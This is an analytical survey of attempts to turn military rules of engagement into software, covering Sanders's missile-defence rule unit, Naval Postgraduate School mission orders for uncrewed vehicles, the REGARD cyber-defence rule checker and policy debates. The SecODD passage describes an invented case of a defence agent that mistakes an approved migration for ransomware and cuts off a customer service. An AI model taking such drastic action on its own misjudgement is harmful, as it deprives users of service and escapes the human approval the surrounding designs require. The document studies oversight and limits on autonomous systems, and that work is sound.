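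## Naval Postgraduate School: missile-defence policies and mission orders for uncrewed vehicles

The US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, teaches serving officers, so some of the people there who turn rules into software have also worked under them. A 2009 thesis on missile defence would let a computer fire unless someone stopped it, while a longer programme on uncrewed vehicles would have the vehicle fire only when someone ordered it to.

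### Why missile defence seemed to need automatic rules

Sanders (2009), in *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, designed the ROE Unit, a component that would decide whether a missile-defence system could fire. Sanders, a lieutenant commander in the US Navy, wrote the thesis for a master's degree in computer science.

The main argument for automation is the lack of time. Before the missile lands, sensors must detect the launch, the system must identify the missile and choose a weapon, and the interceptor must reach it. Sanders concludes that people cannot take part in each decision and should only be able to override the computer. Sanders also considers a defence that stops 99 per cent of missiles a failure, because a single hit can be disastrous.

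Sanders cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who objected in 1985 to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme of the time. Parnas argued that developers could not test the programme's software under realistic conditions, and that an engagement would be too short for anyone to intervene or repair a fault. Sanders treats the short engagement as a reason to automate the ROE, but leaves later researchers to work out how to test the automated rules.

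### From a commander's intent to "shoot"

In Sanders's design, a rule becomes a policy that a machine enforces in five steps:

1. Political leaders, commanders and lawyers work through scenarios and write down the conditions for firing.
2. A maintainer enters each rule as a record with a condition and an action. Sanders hoped that software would eventually translate rules from something close to ordinary English.
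3. The record goes into a rule base. A separate store holds facts about sensors, weapons and the chain of command.
4. When sensor data arrives, an inference engine (a program that draws conclusions from rules and facts) compares it with both stores.
5. The unit returns "shoot", "don't shoot" or "wait", and the software that runs the engagement carries out the decision.

Sanders proposed ten numbered policies, one of which has a variant:

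| Policy | Shoot if... |
|---|---|
| 1 | Three sources provide data on the target |
| 1b | Two sources provide data and an authorised operator accepts the shortfall |
| 2 | The system is tracking a moving threat and has its coordinates, time, speed and weapon type |
| 3 | The engagement falls within a preset window, including its location |
| 4 | The engagement is a set distance, such as 300 miles, outside foreign territory other than the enemy's |
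| 5 | The location or tracking data has been validated |
| 6 | The stored facts are no more than 10 days old |
| 7 | The chance of success is at least 80 per cent |
| 8 | The identified weapon is behaving as the stored facts predict |
| 9 | The event is a threat, even if it first seemed harmless |
| 10 | No higher leader overrides the system |

Most of these conditions are easier to evaluate than "imminent" or "excessive", but the thesis does not specify how they combine. If each policy is enough by itself, policy 10 lets the system fire whenever nobody objects, even with no missile in the air. Sanders presumably meant all of them to apply together:

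(P1 ∨ P1b) ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ … ∧ P10.

This version is instead too restrictive. One of Sanders's four scenarios involves a detected missile that nobody can identify. Policy 2 requires the weapon type, so the system could never fire at that missile, although Sanders wants every threat destroyed. Policy 6 would similarly switch off the whole defence on the eleventh day after an update. The drafter would have to decide which conditions are essential and which the system may waive if a missile would otherwise land.

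Policy 7 has the same difficulty. Suppose the defenders have one interceptor left and it has a 70 per cent chance of success. The policy forbids the shot, so the missile gets through for certain. If they have two interceptors with independent 70 per cent chances, at least one will succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.3² = 0.91,

which passes the test if the 80 per cent applies to the salvo but fails it if the figure applies to each shot.

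#### The sample rules and the submarine

Sanders turned only policies 1, 1b and 2 into sample rules for the rule base, and the rule for policy 2 omits an important condition. The policy concerns objects "identified as a threat", but the sample rule applies whenever coordinates, time, speed and weapon type exist for a moving object, so a friendly test missile would satisfy it.

The stored facts also cause problems. In Sanders's worked example, a radar detects the signature of an enemy weapon, and the system searches for a platform that can respond. It finds a submarine armed with ballistic missiles, but the only weapon recorded as able to reach the enemy country is a land-based ballistic missile. Sanders concludes that the system must either report that nothing can respond or have the submarine's range added to its facts. But ballistic missiles like these attack ground targets and cannot intercept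 a missile in flight. A system that fires automatically would need to distinguish "can reach the enemy's missile" from "can reach the enemy's country", because confusing them could turn a defensive shot into a strike on that country.

The thesis describes a design, with diagrams, sample facts and three sample rules, but reports no working program or test. Sanders recommended more research on whether anyone could reasonably build the system, and asked whether the technology existed for it to find and correct conflicts between its rules.

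### A language for mission orders

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) traces the researchers' programme back to Phoenix, an uncrewed submarine about six feet long that the school tested in the mid-1990s. Phoenix's onboard computer used an inference engine, which worked out what to do by reasoning from rules and facts. It performed well, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove that a mission controlled this way was correct.

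For its successor, Aries, they used a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of stages and fixed transitions between them. This let them check a mission by going through every possible outcome. Sanders's 2009 design returned to the inference engine.

The 2020 report came from a joint project with the defence company Raytheon, which paid for it. The project's main question was whether a robot could correctly follow human orders. To make those orders precise, its researchers used the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which stores a mission as a text file with labelled fields. A standard program can check the file for missing entries and impossible numbers, and other programs can convert it into the code a particular vehicle runs.

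Brutzman's conference slides, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (2020), list twelve task types in the language, including Search, Patrol, Rendezvous, Jam and Attack. None is a warning, so encoding the Sanremo Handbook's rule 23 C on warning shots would require a new type. The 2020 report also found some existing types awkward. Its missions scanned the sea for ships using SampleEnvironment, a task meant for collecting samples to test for chemicals or other hazards.

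Brutzman proposes that an order is clear enough if an officer can read it and say that their own team could carry it out. Few people could say this about an inference engine's rule base, because the actions appear only when the program runs.

### Testing every path

The slides include a small mission for an underwater vehicle:

| Task | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
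| 2. Take a sample in area A | Go to 3 | Go to 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Go to 4 | Go to 4 |
| 4. Meet another vehicle in area C | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

The possible sequences of outcomes in this mission are easy to count by working backwards. There are 2 from task 5, 4 from task 4 and 8 from task 3. Task 2 leads to task 3 or task 5, which gives 8 + 2 = 10. Task 1 leads to task 2 or task 3, so the whole mission has 10 + 8 = 18 sequences, few enough for a tester to run them all in an afternoon.

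The researchers later added a third outcome, for when a vehicle is about to break a constraint. They call the resulting structure a mission execution automaton. If an impending breach in tasks 1 to 4 sends the vehicle to the recovery position, and one in task 5 aborts the mission, the number of sequences rises from 18 to 51. In general, a mission with n tasks and no loops has at most 3ⁿ. For the eight-phase rescue mission in the 2020 report, the limit is

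3⁸ = 6,561.

A computer can run through these quickly. An officer could instead check the 24 individual transitions, three for each phase.

The third outcome suits ROE because the planner must specify in the mission order which task follows it. Rule 53 A, for example, forbids the guard vessel to approach an unidentified craft but does not specify what the vessel should do at the 500-metre line. The planner could have the vessel wait or return to the supply ship.

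Loops make exhaustive testing harder. A vehicle that repeats a search until it finds something has no longest path, so testers cannot list every possible path. According to Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, the programme at first restricted loops and later allowed them if a time-out eventually ends the mission. Someone still has to choose the length of the time-out, and a short one might end a search for a drowning sailor too soon.

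These tests cover the order of the tasks, given the outcomes the vehicle reports. If the vehicle reports "success" when it has found the wrong boat, it will follow a fully tested path to the wrong target. The tests can still rule out other mistakes, such as an attack that begins before the identification task has finished.

### Matching the mission to the vehicle

The programme's second check uses the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal description of missions, tasks, constraints, vehicles and vehicle features, and of the relations between them. One of its rules requires every mission to start with exactly one task.

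Two others concern the vehicle. It must be able to accomplish every task in the mission and to recognise when it is about to break any of the constraints. For mission m and vehicle v, the requirement is

suitable(m, v) → ∀g (task(m, g) → canDo(v, g)) ∧ ∀c (constraint(m, c) → canRecognise(v, c)).

This check is valuable for ROE because a navy could discover in port that a vessel without a camera cannot obey a ban on approaching craft that it has not visually identified. But the check would not find the conflict between the guard vessel's 400-metre camera range and its 500-metre limit, because "can recognise" is a yes-or-no relation that leaves out range and weather.

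Brutzman notes that description logic, the family of logics behind the ontology, cannot express either vehicle rule. A separate query could instead search for a counterexample, such as a constraint with no matching ability on record.

Brutzman and colleagues explain in the 2022 paper that the ontology language, OWL, also has two features that make it awkward for checking orders. First, OWL assumes that some facts may be unknown, so if a planner forgets to enter a first task, the software can infer that one exists instead of reporting an error. Second, OWL allows two names to refer to the same thing, so if the planner enters two first tasks, the software may conclude that "search area A" and "attack" are the same task, unless someone has stated that they differ. The researchers were exploring SHACL, a language for checking whether data has the required form, as a way round these problems.

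The 2022 paper claims that the ontology can show that no possible run of a mission has a robot breaking its constraints. The model does not contain the conditions that show a breach is near, and the proof depends on the assumption that the robot can recognise them. If a constraint forbids attacks near civilians, for example, an engineer enters as a fact that the vehicle can tell when civilians are near, and the proof follows from that entry. The paper also assumes that the mission plan has already settled any competing ethical priorities, which in the guard vessel's profile would include whether to defend the civilian crew.

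### Pirates and a merchant ship

The 2020 report applies the method to four naval scenarios: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship from pirates, and responding to warship signals that seem to come from a hospital ship. The pirate scenario is the closest to an ordinary ROE problem, because the vehicle has to move from watching to warning and perhaps to killing, far from the ship that controls it. The mission goes like this:

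1. **Launch and search.** The vehicle looks for the merchant ship and the pirates' small boats.
2. **Approach and track.** It classifies each contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. A person must confirm the classification.
3. **Warn.** The vehicle warns the pirates. The commander controls the pace of the escalation.
4. **Attack.** The vehicle may use lethal force only if the commander has ordered it. It attacks to defend the ship if the pirates provoke it, and stays with the merchant.

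The vehicle also needs instructions for when it runs low on fuel or ammunition. Brutzman and colleagues ask whether a vehicle with few rounds left should fight to the finish or stand in reserve. No measure in an ROE catalogue would settle this, since the rules may permit both options.

The order to attack is much like the release of a retained measure, but the scenario does not make clear when the commander must give it. The report allows people to authorise critical steps in real time or in advance. An advance order to "attack if provoked" would leave the vehicle to determine whether a man waving a rifle counts as provocation.

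The report also suggests encoding ROE as "time-outs for delegation" but does not explain the phrase. It could mean that the vehicle's authority to attack expires after, say, ten minutes, or that the vehicle gains that authority if the commander has not answered by then. A programmer who guessed wrong would reverse the rule's effect.

Sanders's missile-defence system and the vehicle in the pirate scenario would respond differently to silence from a superior. Let V mean that a superior has vetoed the shot and A that a superior has approved it. If all other conditions are met, the missile-defence system may fire if ¬V, while the vehicle may fire only if A. When an enemy jams the radio, neither message arrives, so V and A are both false, and the missile-defence system fires while the vehicle waits. Both responses suit their tasks, since a few minutes' delay may be fatal in missile defence, while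 the pirate mission is long and emphasises restraint. Each measure should therefore specify its own fallback for when communications fail.

Brutzman and colleagues also propose digital signatures, so that a vehicle can verify who sent an order, and a shared ledger that would reveal missing messages. These would help with retained measures, because an enemy could not easily forge a release. But a signature would not catch a sender's mistake, such as the wrong rule number in the Sanremo Handbook's specimen message.

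#### The hospital ship

In the hospital ship scenario, an enemy arranges for a friendly or neutral hospital ship to emit a warship's electronic signals. A swarm that reacts to the signals alone attacks the ship, which is a war crime. With the added constraints, the vehicles compare the signals with other information and need a person's authorisation to attack, so they report the threat and search for whoever is responsible.

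The two versions illustrate well why one sensor should not trigger an attack, but they are weaker evidence that the method works, because the planners who wrote the second version knew about the trick. The enemy might also deceive the person who confirms the classification. At Kunduz, Klein received a person's confirmation seven times.

### Constraints on tasks instead of a catalogue

The researchers hold that ethical constraints inform a mission plan but do not define it. A planner first lays out the tasks, then attaches constraints to the whole mission or to particular tasks. In an ROE catalogue, a measure instead applies to a kind of action, whatever task it occurs in.

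Attaching constraints to tasks removes some of the difficulties that the guard vessel had. The planner can apply the 500-metre limit to the patrol task and leave it off a task called "approach and identify", so no program has to work out whether rule 53 B is an exception to 53 A. The vehicle also cannot start a task that its orders do not contain, so the mission is restrictive by default, at least for whole tasks. Because one mission has only a few tasks, a tester can try every combination of outcomes, which would be impossible for every situation that a catalogue might cover.

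The main cost is in reuse. Suppose a navy has 12 vessels with five missions each, and the 500-metre limit applies to three tasks in each mission. If the force commander changes the limit to 800 metres, planners must update

12 × 5 × 3 = 180

entries. If they miss one, that vessel will keep to the old limit during one task. The ontology would not detect the mistake, since a mission with a 500-metre limit is perfectly coherent.

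The software would also fail to detect a missing constraint. Brutzman and colleagues want their queries to establish whether a mission satisfies the ROE, but the software needs a list of the ROE to compare the mission with. The ontology concepts they describe include neither a measure number nor a granting authority. Arkin's ethical governor at least recorded where each constraint came from.

If the constraints exist only in the mission file, an officer who edits the tasks can also delete a limit that NATO's Council imposed, perhaps by accident while copying an old mission.

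Self-defence also fits badly, because the need for it can arise during any task. If attackers fire on the guard vessel while it is searching, the search has neither succeeded nor failed, and the vessel may not be about to break a constraint. The planner would have to give every task an extra exit for when the vessel is attacked, or leave self-defence to a separate part of the software that the path tests do not cover.

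A navy could combine the two approaches by keeping one numbered profile and generating the mission constraints from it. Each measure would list the types of task it affects, so that 53 A applied to every Search and Patrol task, and each constraint would carry the number of its measure. A change to the profile would update all 180 entries, and a query could find any task that lacked a required constraint. Planners would still have to choose the next task for each possible breach and retest the missions after every change. Brutzman and colleagues more modestly recommend a set of tested templates for common mission phases.

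### Sea trials, simulations and operational use

Phoenix and Aries both ran missions at sea, but neither had ethical constraints in its software. Their trials therefore support the general approach to vehicle control, and the Aries trials also support the testing of mission paths. They provide no evidence that a vehicle at sea can recognise when it is about to breach such a constraint and respond correctly.

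By 2020 the researchers had demonstrated the three-outcome logic in a simulation of the rescue of the sailor overboard, with a person interacting with the program as it ran. They had also written the other scenarios and converted them into the ontology's format. But the 2020 report still called for demonstrations of the full method on all the missions, and listed automatic testing of every path in every mission as future work. The programme's own simulator needed an upgrade before it could run missions in the latest version of the language.

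The 2022 paper describes the framework as having "tested operational maturity", but the sea trials it mentions were of Phoenix and Aries. Neither the report nor the paper describes a navy using the ontology or the constraint logic in operations.

Brutzman and colleagues propose that uncrewed vehicles should qualify for missions much as sailors do, in four levels. The lowest level would cover rescues close to the ship, and the highest would cover the use of lethal force against an enemy who uses deception. Testers would keep a record for each version of the hardware and software, and some tests would try to provoke the vehicle into breaking a constraint. If those tests used real sensors, they could check whether the vehicle can recognise a breach, which an engineer simply asserts in the ontology.

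## REGARD, 2023: rules of engagement for automated cyber defence

*REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents rules of engagement for automated cyber defence. The system it describes checks each action that a defence program proposes, then allows or blocks it. The design relies on the fact that a program defending a computer network, unlike an uncrewed vehicle at sea, can often read the relevant facts directly, such as which file it is about to delete. Four of the five researchers worked at Mississippi State University and the fifth, Benjamin Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory, a US research centre.

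### Detecting an intrusion and responding to it

An intrusion detection system looks for signs of an attack on a network, and an intrusion response system decides what to do about it. *DeepStage* (2026) lists typical responses, such as recording more activity, disabling suspicious accounts, isolating infected computers and restoring damaged settings. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) reports that response, unlike detection, is still manual. Automating response is risky because a mistake can shut down the service it was meant to protect.

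REGARD extends the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), a design from a NATO research group. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) imagine enemy malware aboard a military vehicle whose radio link is jammed, so no human expert can help. The agent may delete or quarantine software, but only under "the appropriate rules of engagement" and only on its own computer. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent might break a friendly computer, and argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the deaths or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

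REGARD adds a component to store and apply such rules. The whole system works in five steps:

1. The monitoring component collects data from the network.
2. The analysis component looks for threats.
3. The planning component proposes actions against each threat.
4. REGARD compares each action with the rules.
5. The execution component carries out the result.

### A rule and its application

Each rule has seven fields. The first four describe the actions it covers and the other three set the result. This example comes from a case study of a website:

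| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ID | Identifies the rule | WEB-FE-XSS-1 |
| Source | User name or network address behind the action | Any |
| Action | Create, read, update or delete | DELETE |
| Scope | Part of the system affected | "/", meaning the whole website |
| Constraint | Allow, deny or allowWithLog | Deny |
| Final action | What REGARD passes on | Return error 404, "not found" |
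| Handler | Optional code for complicated cases | None |

In the case study, the planning component proposes letting the address 1.2.3.4 delete the page /products. REGARD receives the action, the source and the target. The rule covers any source and any deletion, and /products is part of the website, so REGARD replaces the deletion with the 404 error.

This looks more like ordinary access control than a rule of engagement, because it stops an outside visitor and returns an error message. Panigrahi and colleagues mention better examples elsewhere, such as preventing the defence program itself from changing Windows settings.

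A "domain expert", someone who knows the organisation's business and security needs, writes and validates the rules. The expert can edit them on a web page or upload them in bulk, and the system can track versions. A system administrator runs the software and backs up the rules. Each kind of system has a template that limits what the expert can enter. The website template, for example, accepts only standard web commands in the action field.

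REGARD forbids any action that its rules don't permit. Panigrahi and colleagues consider this safer than listing forbidden actions, but they acknowledge that the expert then has to write and maintain rules for every action the defence might need.

### When two rules match

If several rules match an action, REGARD applies the most restrictive one. For example, if one rule denies deletions in /users and another allows them in /users/admin, REGARD blocks the deletion of /users/admin, although the second rule is more specific and a person might read it as an exception.

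Let P(a) mean that a rule allows action a and F(a) that a rule denies it. Leaving handlers aside, REGARD's scheme is

allowed(a) = P(a) ∧ ¬F(a).

This is the first formula for the Sanremo Handbook without the exceptions. REGARD does not have to protect a right of self-defence, but it still cannot express an exception like rule 53 B. To allow deletions only in /users/admin, the expert has to remove the denial for /users and rely on the default to block deletions elsewhere.

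The formula also means that a denial changes the decision only if it overlaps a permission. All four rules in the published case studies are denials, so on their own they would block every response, just as an empty rule book would. Denials become useful once an expert adds a broad permission, as with the guard vessel's ban on disabling fire.

Giving priority to restrictions suits a system with several layers of checks. In *CyberLLM* (2026), a paper on car security, fixed rules check each response and a language model then judges whether it serves the stated objective. The response goes ahead only if it passes both checks, so the model might mistakenly block a useful response but cannot authorise one that the rules forbid.

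However, the more restrictive result is not always safer. If ransomware is spreading between computers, a rule that stops the defence program from isolating them keeps the service running for a few minutes, but the ransomware may then take down all of it.

### A demonstration with one input

Panigrahi and colleagues demonstrated the rules in a single Python file, using a second case study about managing a network. One rule denies new connections to a DNS server, which translates website names into addresses, and the other denies changes to the firewall. They gave the program one proposal, to let 1.2.3.4 connect to the DNS server, and it printed "CLOSED", meaning that REGARD had refused the connection.

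This is weak evidence that the rule worked, because the program also refuses by default. The printed output reads "CLOSED", which matches the default refusal, while the rule's refusal reads "return CLOSED". The researchers may have shortened the text, but the test cannot show whether the rule worked or the program never matched it.

The default would also have hidden a mistake in the firewall rule. In the case study, the rule protects the address 10.10.10.10, but the Python version has 10.10.10.20 and leaves out the constraint. A proposal to change the firewall at 10.10.10.10 would therefore match no rule, and the default would still give the right answer.

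A proposal that the rules allowed would have been a better test. However, the printed code has no step for passing on an allowed proposal, so it would return an empty list of actions.

The paper reports no measurements, such as how long a check takes or how often REGARD blocks a useful response. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues describe trying an AICA prototype with six teams in Estonia in 2022. The teams' tasks included monitoring a simulated power grid. The trial evaluated how much the agent helped human operators, so it is not evidence about REGARD's rules.

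### Why networks are easier to write rules for

File paths and network addresses already identify the objects in a network exactly, whereas the guard vessel's programmer had to decide what counted as "approaching". The list of possible actions can also be short. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), the defence agents act on computers through a set of prepared commands, which a rule-writer could go through one by one.

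The demonstration searches for plain text using YARA, a tool for finding patterns in files, so a rule for 10.10.10.20 would also match 10.10.10.205, which contains it. Fixing this is much easier than defining "imminent", because a programmer can write a more exact pattern.

Many of the conditions are also directly observable. REGARD's website rule, for example, depends only on text in the proposal. By contrast, *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) has ten numbered ROE for a simulated military checkpoint. The first bans violent force unless sensor evidence confirms "hostile intent", and giving that rule a number and a priority level does not make its condition easier to evaluate.

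#### Attack or routine maintenance

REGARD's conditions are easy to check partly because another component has already decided whether an attack is happening. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) give an invented example of that decision going wrong in *SecODD*, a framework for limiting cyber-defence agents. While staff carry out an approved migration, an agent sees a server renaming many files, concludes that it has ransomware, and cuts off a service that customers are using.

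A basic REGARD rule could not have distinguished the attack from the migration, because it evaluates only the action, source and target, and the proposal to isolate the server is the same in both cases. The expert could add a handler that checks the maintenance calendar, but it would work only if staff kept the calendar up to date. Kang and colleagues would limit the agent to advising people when that information is missing, and would require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything.

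*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in large data transfers, which may be theft on one computer and a scheduled backup on another. Each agent has a file of local facts, such as which parts of the network to trust. A language model investigates but may request only actions on a fixed list, and ordinary software checks each request before carrying it out.

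Barbieri and colleagues also measured results. They ran 18 trials of an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware campaign, on a small test network:

| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| The software accepted the request and contained the attack | 13 |
| The software rejected a report in the wrong format | 4 |
| The agent decided not to act | 1 |

The strict check therefore made the defenders miss four chances to stop a real attack. The trials did not measure how often the agents would block legitimate traffic. The software also acted without checking that the target appeared in the data the agent had examined; the researchers checked this afterwards.

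#### Actions that people can undo

Unlike a gun crew's shots, some cyber responses can be rehearsed in simulation, and some can be reversed, which makes a mistaken permission less harmful. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that can end a login session alone but needs a person's authorisation to wipe data. The agent must write a script to reverse each action it proposes. It also tests each containment action on a simulated copy of the network first, which could reveal, for example, that isolating one machine would cut off the only DNS server.

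Undoing an action does not always undo its effects. In the migration scenario, staff can reconnect the server, but customers have already lost the service. If the isolated computer is steering a drone, a few seconds of isolation may be enough to lose it. REGARD has no field for whether an action is reversible, so the expert writing the rule has to know.

### How close REGARD comes to a military profile

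| Feature of military ROE | Closest match in REGARD | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Political authorisation | A domain expert validates the rules | No separate authority grants them |
| Retained measures | The design promises human confirmation | The rule format has no value for it |
| Parameters | Fields with values limited by a template | No standard field for time or quantity |
| Interpretive guidance | A short description of each rule ID | No explanation of purpose or hard cases |

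The lack of political authorisation matters little while an organisation is protecting its own network, but Panigrahi and colleagues include counterattack among the possible responses. They want people to examine rules closely before a program affects a foreign network. Yet such a rule has the same format as any other, so the expert who protects a web page could also permit an attack on a computer abroad. A field naming the authority that granted each rule would at least let the software reject a permission from someone not entitled to give it.

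The format has no way to mark an action as needing human confirmation, although Panigrahi and colleagues make such actions one of three categories, alongside fully automatic and forbidden ones. The value allowWithLog records an action for an administrator to study but does not make the program wait. The web page can ask for an administrator's input, but the paper does not specify what happens if nobody answers.

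*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) comes closer to retention, because its rules can require approval before the system contains a medium-risk threat. It also recommends recording the decision separately from the technical result, because a firewall error after an approval could otherwise look like a refusal. Kang and colleagues require two people to approve the actions with the greatest impact.

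Parameters are the closest match, and REGARD's templates are stricter than the Handbook's free-text blanks. But REGARD lacks limits on quantity, which could cause trouble because it checks each action separately. Suppose a website needs at least four of its ten servers, and a rule allows the agent to isolate any infected one. If seven were infected, each proposal to isolate one could pass the check, but together they would leave only three servers running. Oktenli, in a commentary for the Modern War Institute, warns that checking actions one at a time misses harm that builds up over a sequence.

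Two 2026 designs add some of the missing limits. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) turns a security tester's written instructions into a formal contract, including a cap of 10,000 web requests, but leaves out the dates on which testing may take place. Kang and colleagues include time. If A is the set of assets, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and R the possible responses, the agent's authority is a set

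U ⊆ A × T × D × R.

An organisation could therefore allow an agent to isolate an office computer on a normal working day but not during a migration. Further conditions can temporarily widen this authority, for example during a severe ransomware attack, much as a dormant military rule does when it takes effect.

REGARD gives almost no guidance on how to interpret its rules. One sample description is just "DDos Attack". Rules that match text need less interpretation than a phrase like "minimum force", but an expert who inherits the ban on firewall changes would not know whether it guards against intruders or against mistakes by the defence program, which makes it hard to judge when the ban is safe to remove.

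### Military rules for defensive agents in 2026

Armed forces are still deciding how much authority to give such agents. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the US Army Cyber Institute, argues that ROE and operational authorities need revisiting because they assume a human decision-maker.

In April 2026 the US Army discussed the problem with executives from 14 technology companies at a tabletop exercise. The scenario involved AI-driven attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). Army Cyber Command then began work on a scale of acceptable risk for AI agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal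 cyber adviser, suggested that human involvement might differ between peacetime and conflict.

A system like REGARD could store a set of rules for each. Someone would still need the authority to switch between them, and the attacks in the Army's scenario might leave that person very little time to decide.

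## Proposals to regulate military AI through rules of engagement, and the objections

Armed forces could also use ROE to control the people who operate AI systems, without making the systems apply the rules. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues for this in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This approach would avoid most of the problems of translating rules into code, because people would still interpret the rules.

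### Vestner's reasons and examples

International law has no specific guidance on military AI, and governments are still negotiating over it. Vestner thinks ROE could fill part of the gap, since modern armed forces already use them widely. ROE combine political, military and legal considerations, and drafters could add ethical ones, such as how much error is acceptable. Drafters can also write different rules for different uses, because an autonomous weapon needs different limits from a program that manages health care. ROE usually name the commanders who may change them during an operation, so the rules can be exact without being permanent.

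Vestner suggests several subjects for such rules. The right-hand column adds how far software could enforce each one.

| Subject of the rule | Could software enforce it? |
|---|---|
| The area or tasks for which operators may use the system | Yes, if it has reliable data on both |
| Direct, shared or supervisory human control | It can require a button press, but cannot tell whether the person thought first |
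| Time checks | Yes |
| Specific targets to engage or leave alone | Only as well as it can identify them |
| Unexpected events that the system must flag | Only those it can recognise as unexpected |
| When commanders must seek legal advice | It can require a lawyer's name |
| A new legal review if the algorithm develops new features | It can detect a changed version, but not what the change means in law |

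### Who applies the rule

Suppose the guard vessel's profile allowed the use of its automatic identification software only in area A. That sentence could serve three different aims.

| Aim | What happens when the vessel leaves area A |
|---|---|
| Govern people's use of the system | The operator ashore knows the rule and switches the software off |
| Make the system enforce the rule on itself | A program compares the vessel's position with the boundary and switches the software off |
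| Make the system interpret the rule | A language model reads the sentence and works out what it requires |

Vestner mainly argues for governing how people use AI. Software could also easily enforce zones and time checks, and Vestner mentions pre-set instructions to the system, but none of the examples requires a machine to interpret a rule. The proposal is therefore a good reason to mention AI in a profile, but is not evidence that a machine could obey one.

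Vestner does not draft a sample measure, but one in the style of the Sanremo Handbook might read: "Use of (SPECIFY system) for (SPECIFY tasks) in (SPECIFY area) under (SPECIFY direct, shared or supervisory) control is permitted." It could use one of the Handbook's spare numbers.

A limit on error would be harder to write. Suppose a rule allows only identification software that is right 95 per cent of the time, for fighters and civilians alike. Among 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the software would label 475 fighters and 25 civilians as fighters. Among 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it would label about 10 fighters and 50 civilians as fighters, so about five in six of those would be civilians. The software meets the limit in both cases, but a commander could rely on it only in the first.

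Limits are also harder to change in software. A commander can send an operator a new limit in one message, but engineers may need to retest a program after changing a limit inside it.

### British submissions to the UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, in a group of experts under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Britain submitted a paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints* for the group's August 2018 meeting. According to C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, the paper required every new weapon to let its operators follow "human-set ROE and targeting policies". On this wording, operators follow the ROE, and designers must make that possible.

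The British paper also gives examples of weapons that apply limits by themselves. Defences against rockets and mortars may have to fire too quickly for direct human control, so people set the engagement parameters beforehand. C4ISRNET's reporter called the British approach almost a "human-in-the-code" model, in which humans exercise control through the weapon's design and programming. That reading goes further than the requirement about operators. The parameters for shooting down a rocket can also be much simpler than an ROE profile.

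The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts document on the application of International Humanitarian Law* (2022) proposed that the group write a manual on autonomous weapons. The proposed outline consists largely of questions, including how best to draft ROE and how different levels of autonomy affect the way forces apply them. Another is how the ROE should reflect limits set by weapons reviews, the legal checks that states make on new weapons. For example, if a review approved a drone only for use over open sea, that limit could become an instruction to operators or a boundary in the drone's software. The outline leaves both possible.

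The officials were firmer about responsibility. They said that an autonomous system may help people take precautions to protect civilians, but that those who plan or decide on an attack cannot delegate that duty to the system. The British submissions therefore support rules for people and accept that a weapon may enforce some limits on itself, but neither suggests that a weapon should interpret its ROE.

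Other official statements place responsibility on people. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Australia, which is not a NATO member, issued a Defence AI Policy in March 2026. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, the armed forces were still reviewing the doctrine that would turn the policy into a working standard.

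None of these statements announces machine-readable ROE. No move toward them by NATO or a member state is publicly known, though one could be under way in secret.

### Schieman's three difficulties

Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, argues that armies should develop autonomous weapons because these might follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022), of the US Military Academy, accepts for the sake of argument that an acceptable weapon would have to follow the law, but replies that following it is much harder than it sounds.

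#### Different kinds of rules

Some rules prescribe a specific act in a specific situation, like an instruction in a computer program, while others are as general as "treat people with respect". Rules can also require, forbid or allow something. Schieman thinks most people grasp these differences intuitively, but a designer has to represent each one in the machine.

A catalogue removes much of the difficulty of encoding rules of engagement, because its measures have a similar form and a programmer can record whether each one permits, prohibits or requires an action. Even so, rule 10 B in the Sanremo Handbook is worded as a permission but works as a limit. The most general rules, such as the ban on excessive harm to civilians, are also largely missing from the machine-readable profile, though the machine's actions must still comply with them.

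#### Shifting meanings

Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that a high standard of reasonableness makes this rule very restrictive and a low one makes it very loose, and that communities may differ over what is reasonable. Speakers also leave out exceptions they expect listeners to supply. When Schieman tells his son not to hit people, he means something closer to "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you".

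Numbered measures help where a drafter can fill a blank with a distance or a list, but they do not help interpret "imminent". The German and British accounts of ISAF's rule 421 show that even the same rule number can have opposite meanings. The Handbook's permission to approach "within" a set distance also depends on something the drafter expected readers to supply. A catalogue still makes such terms easier to find, so a programmer can mark the ones that need a person's judgement.

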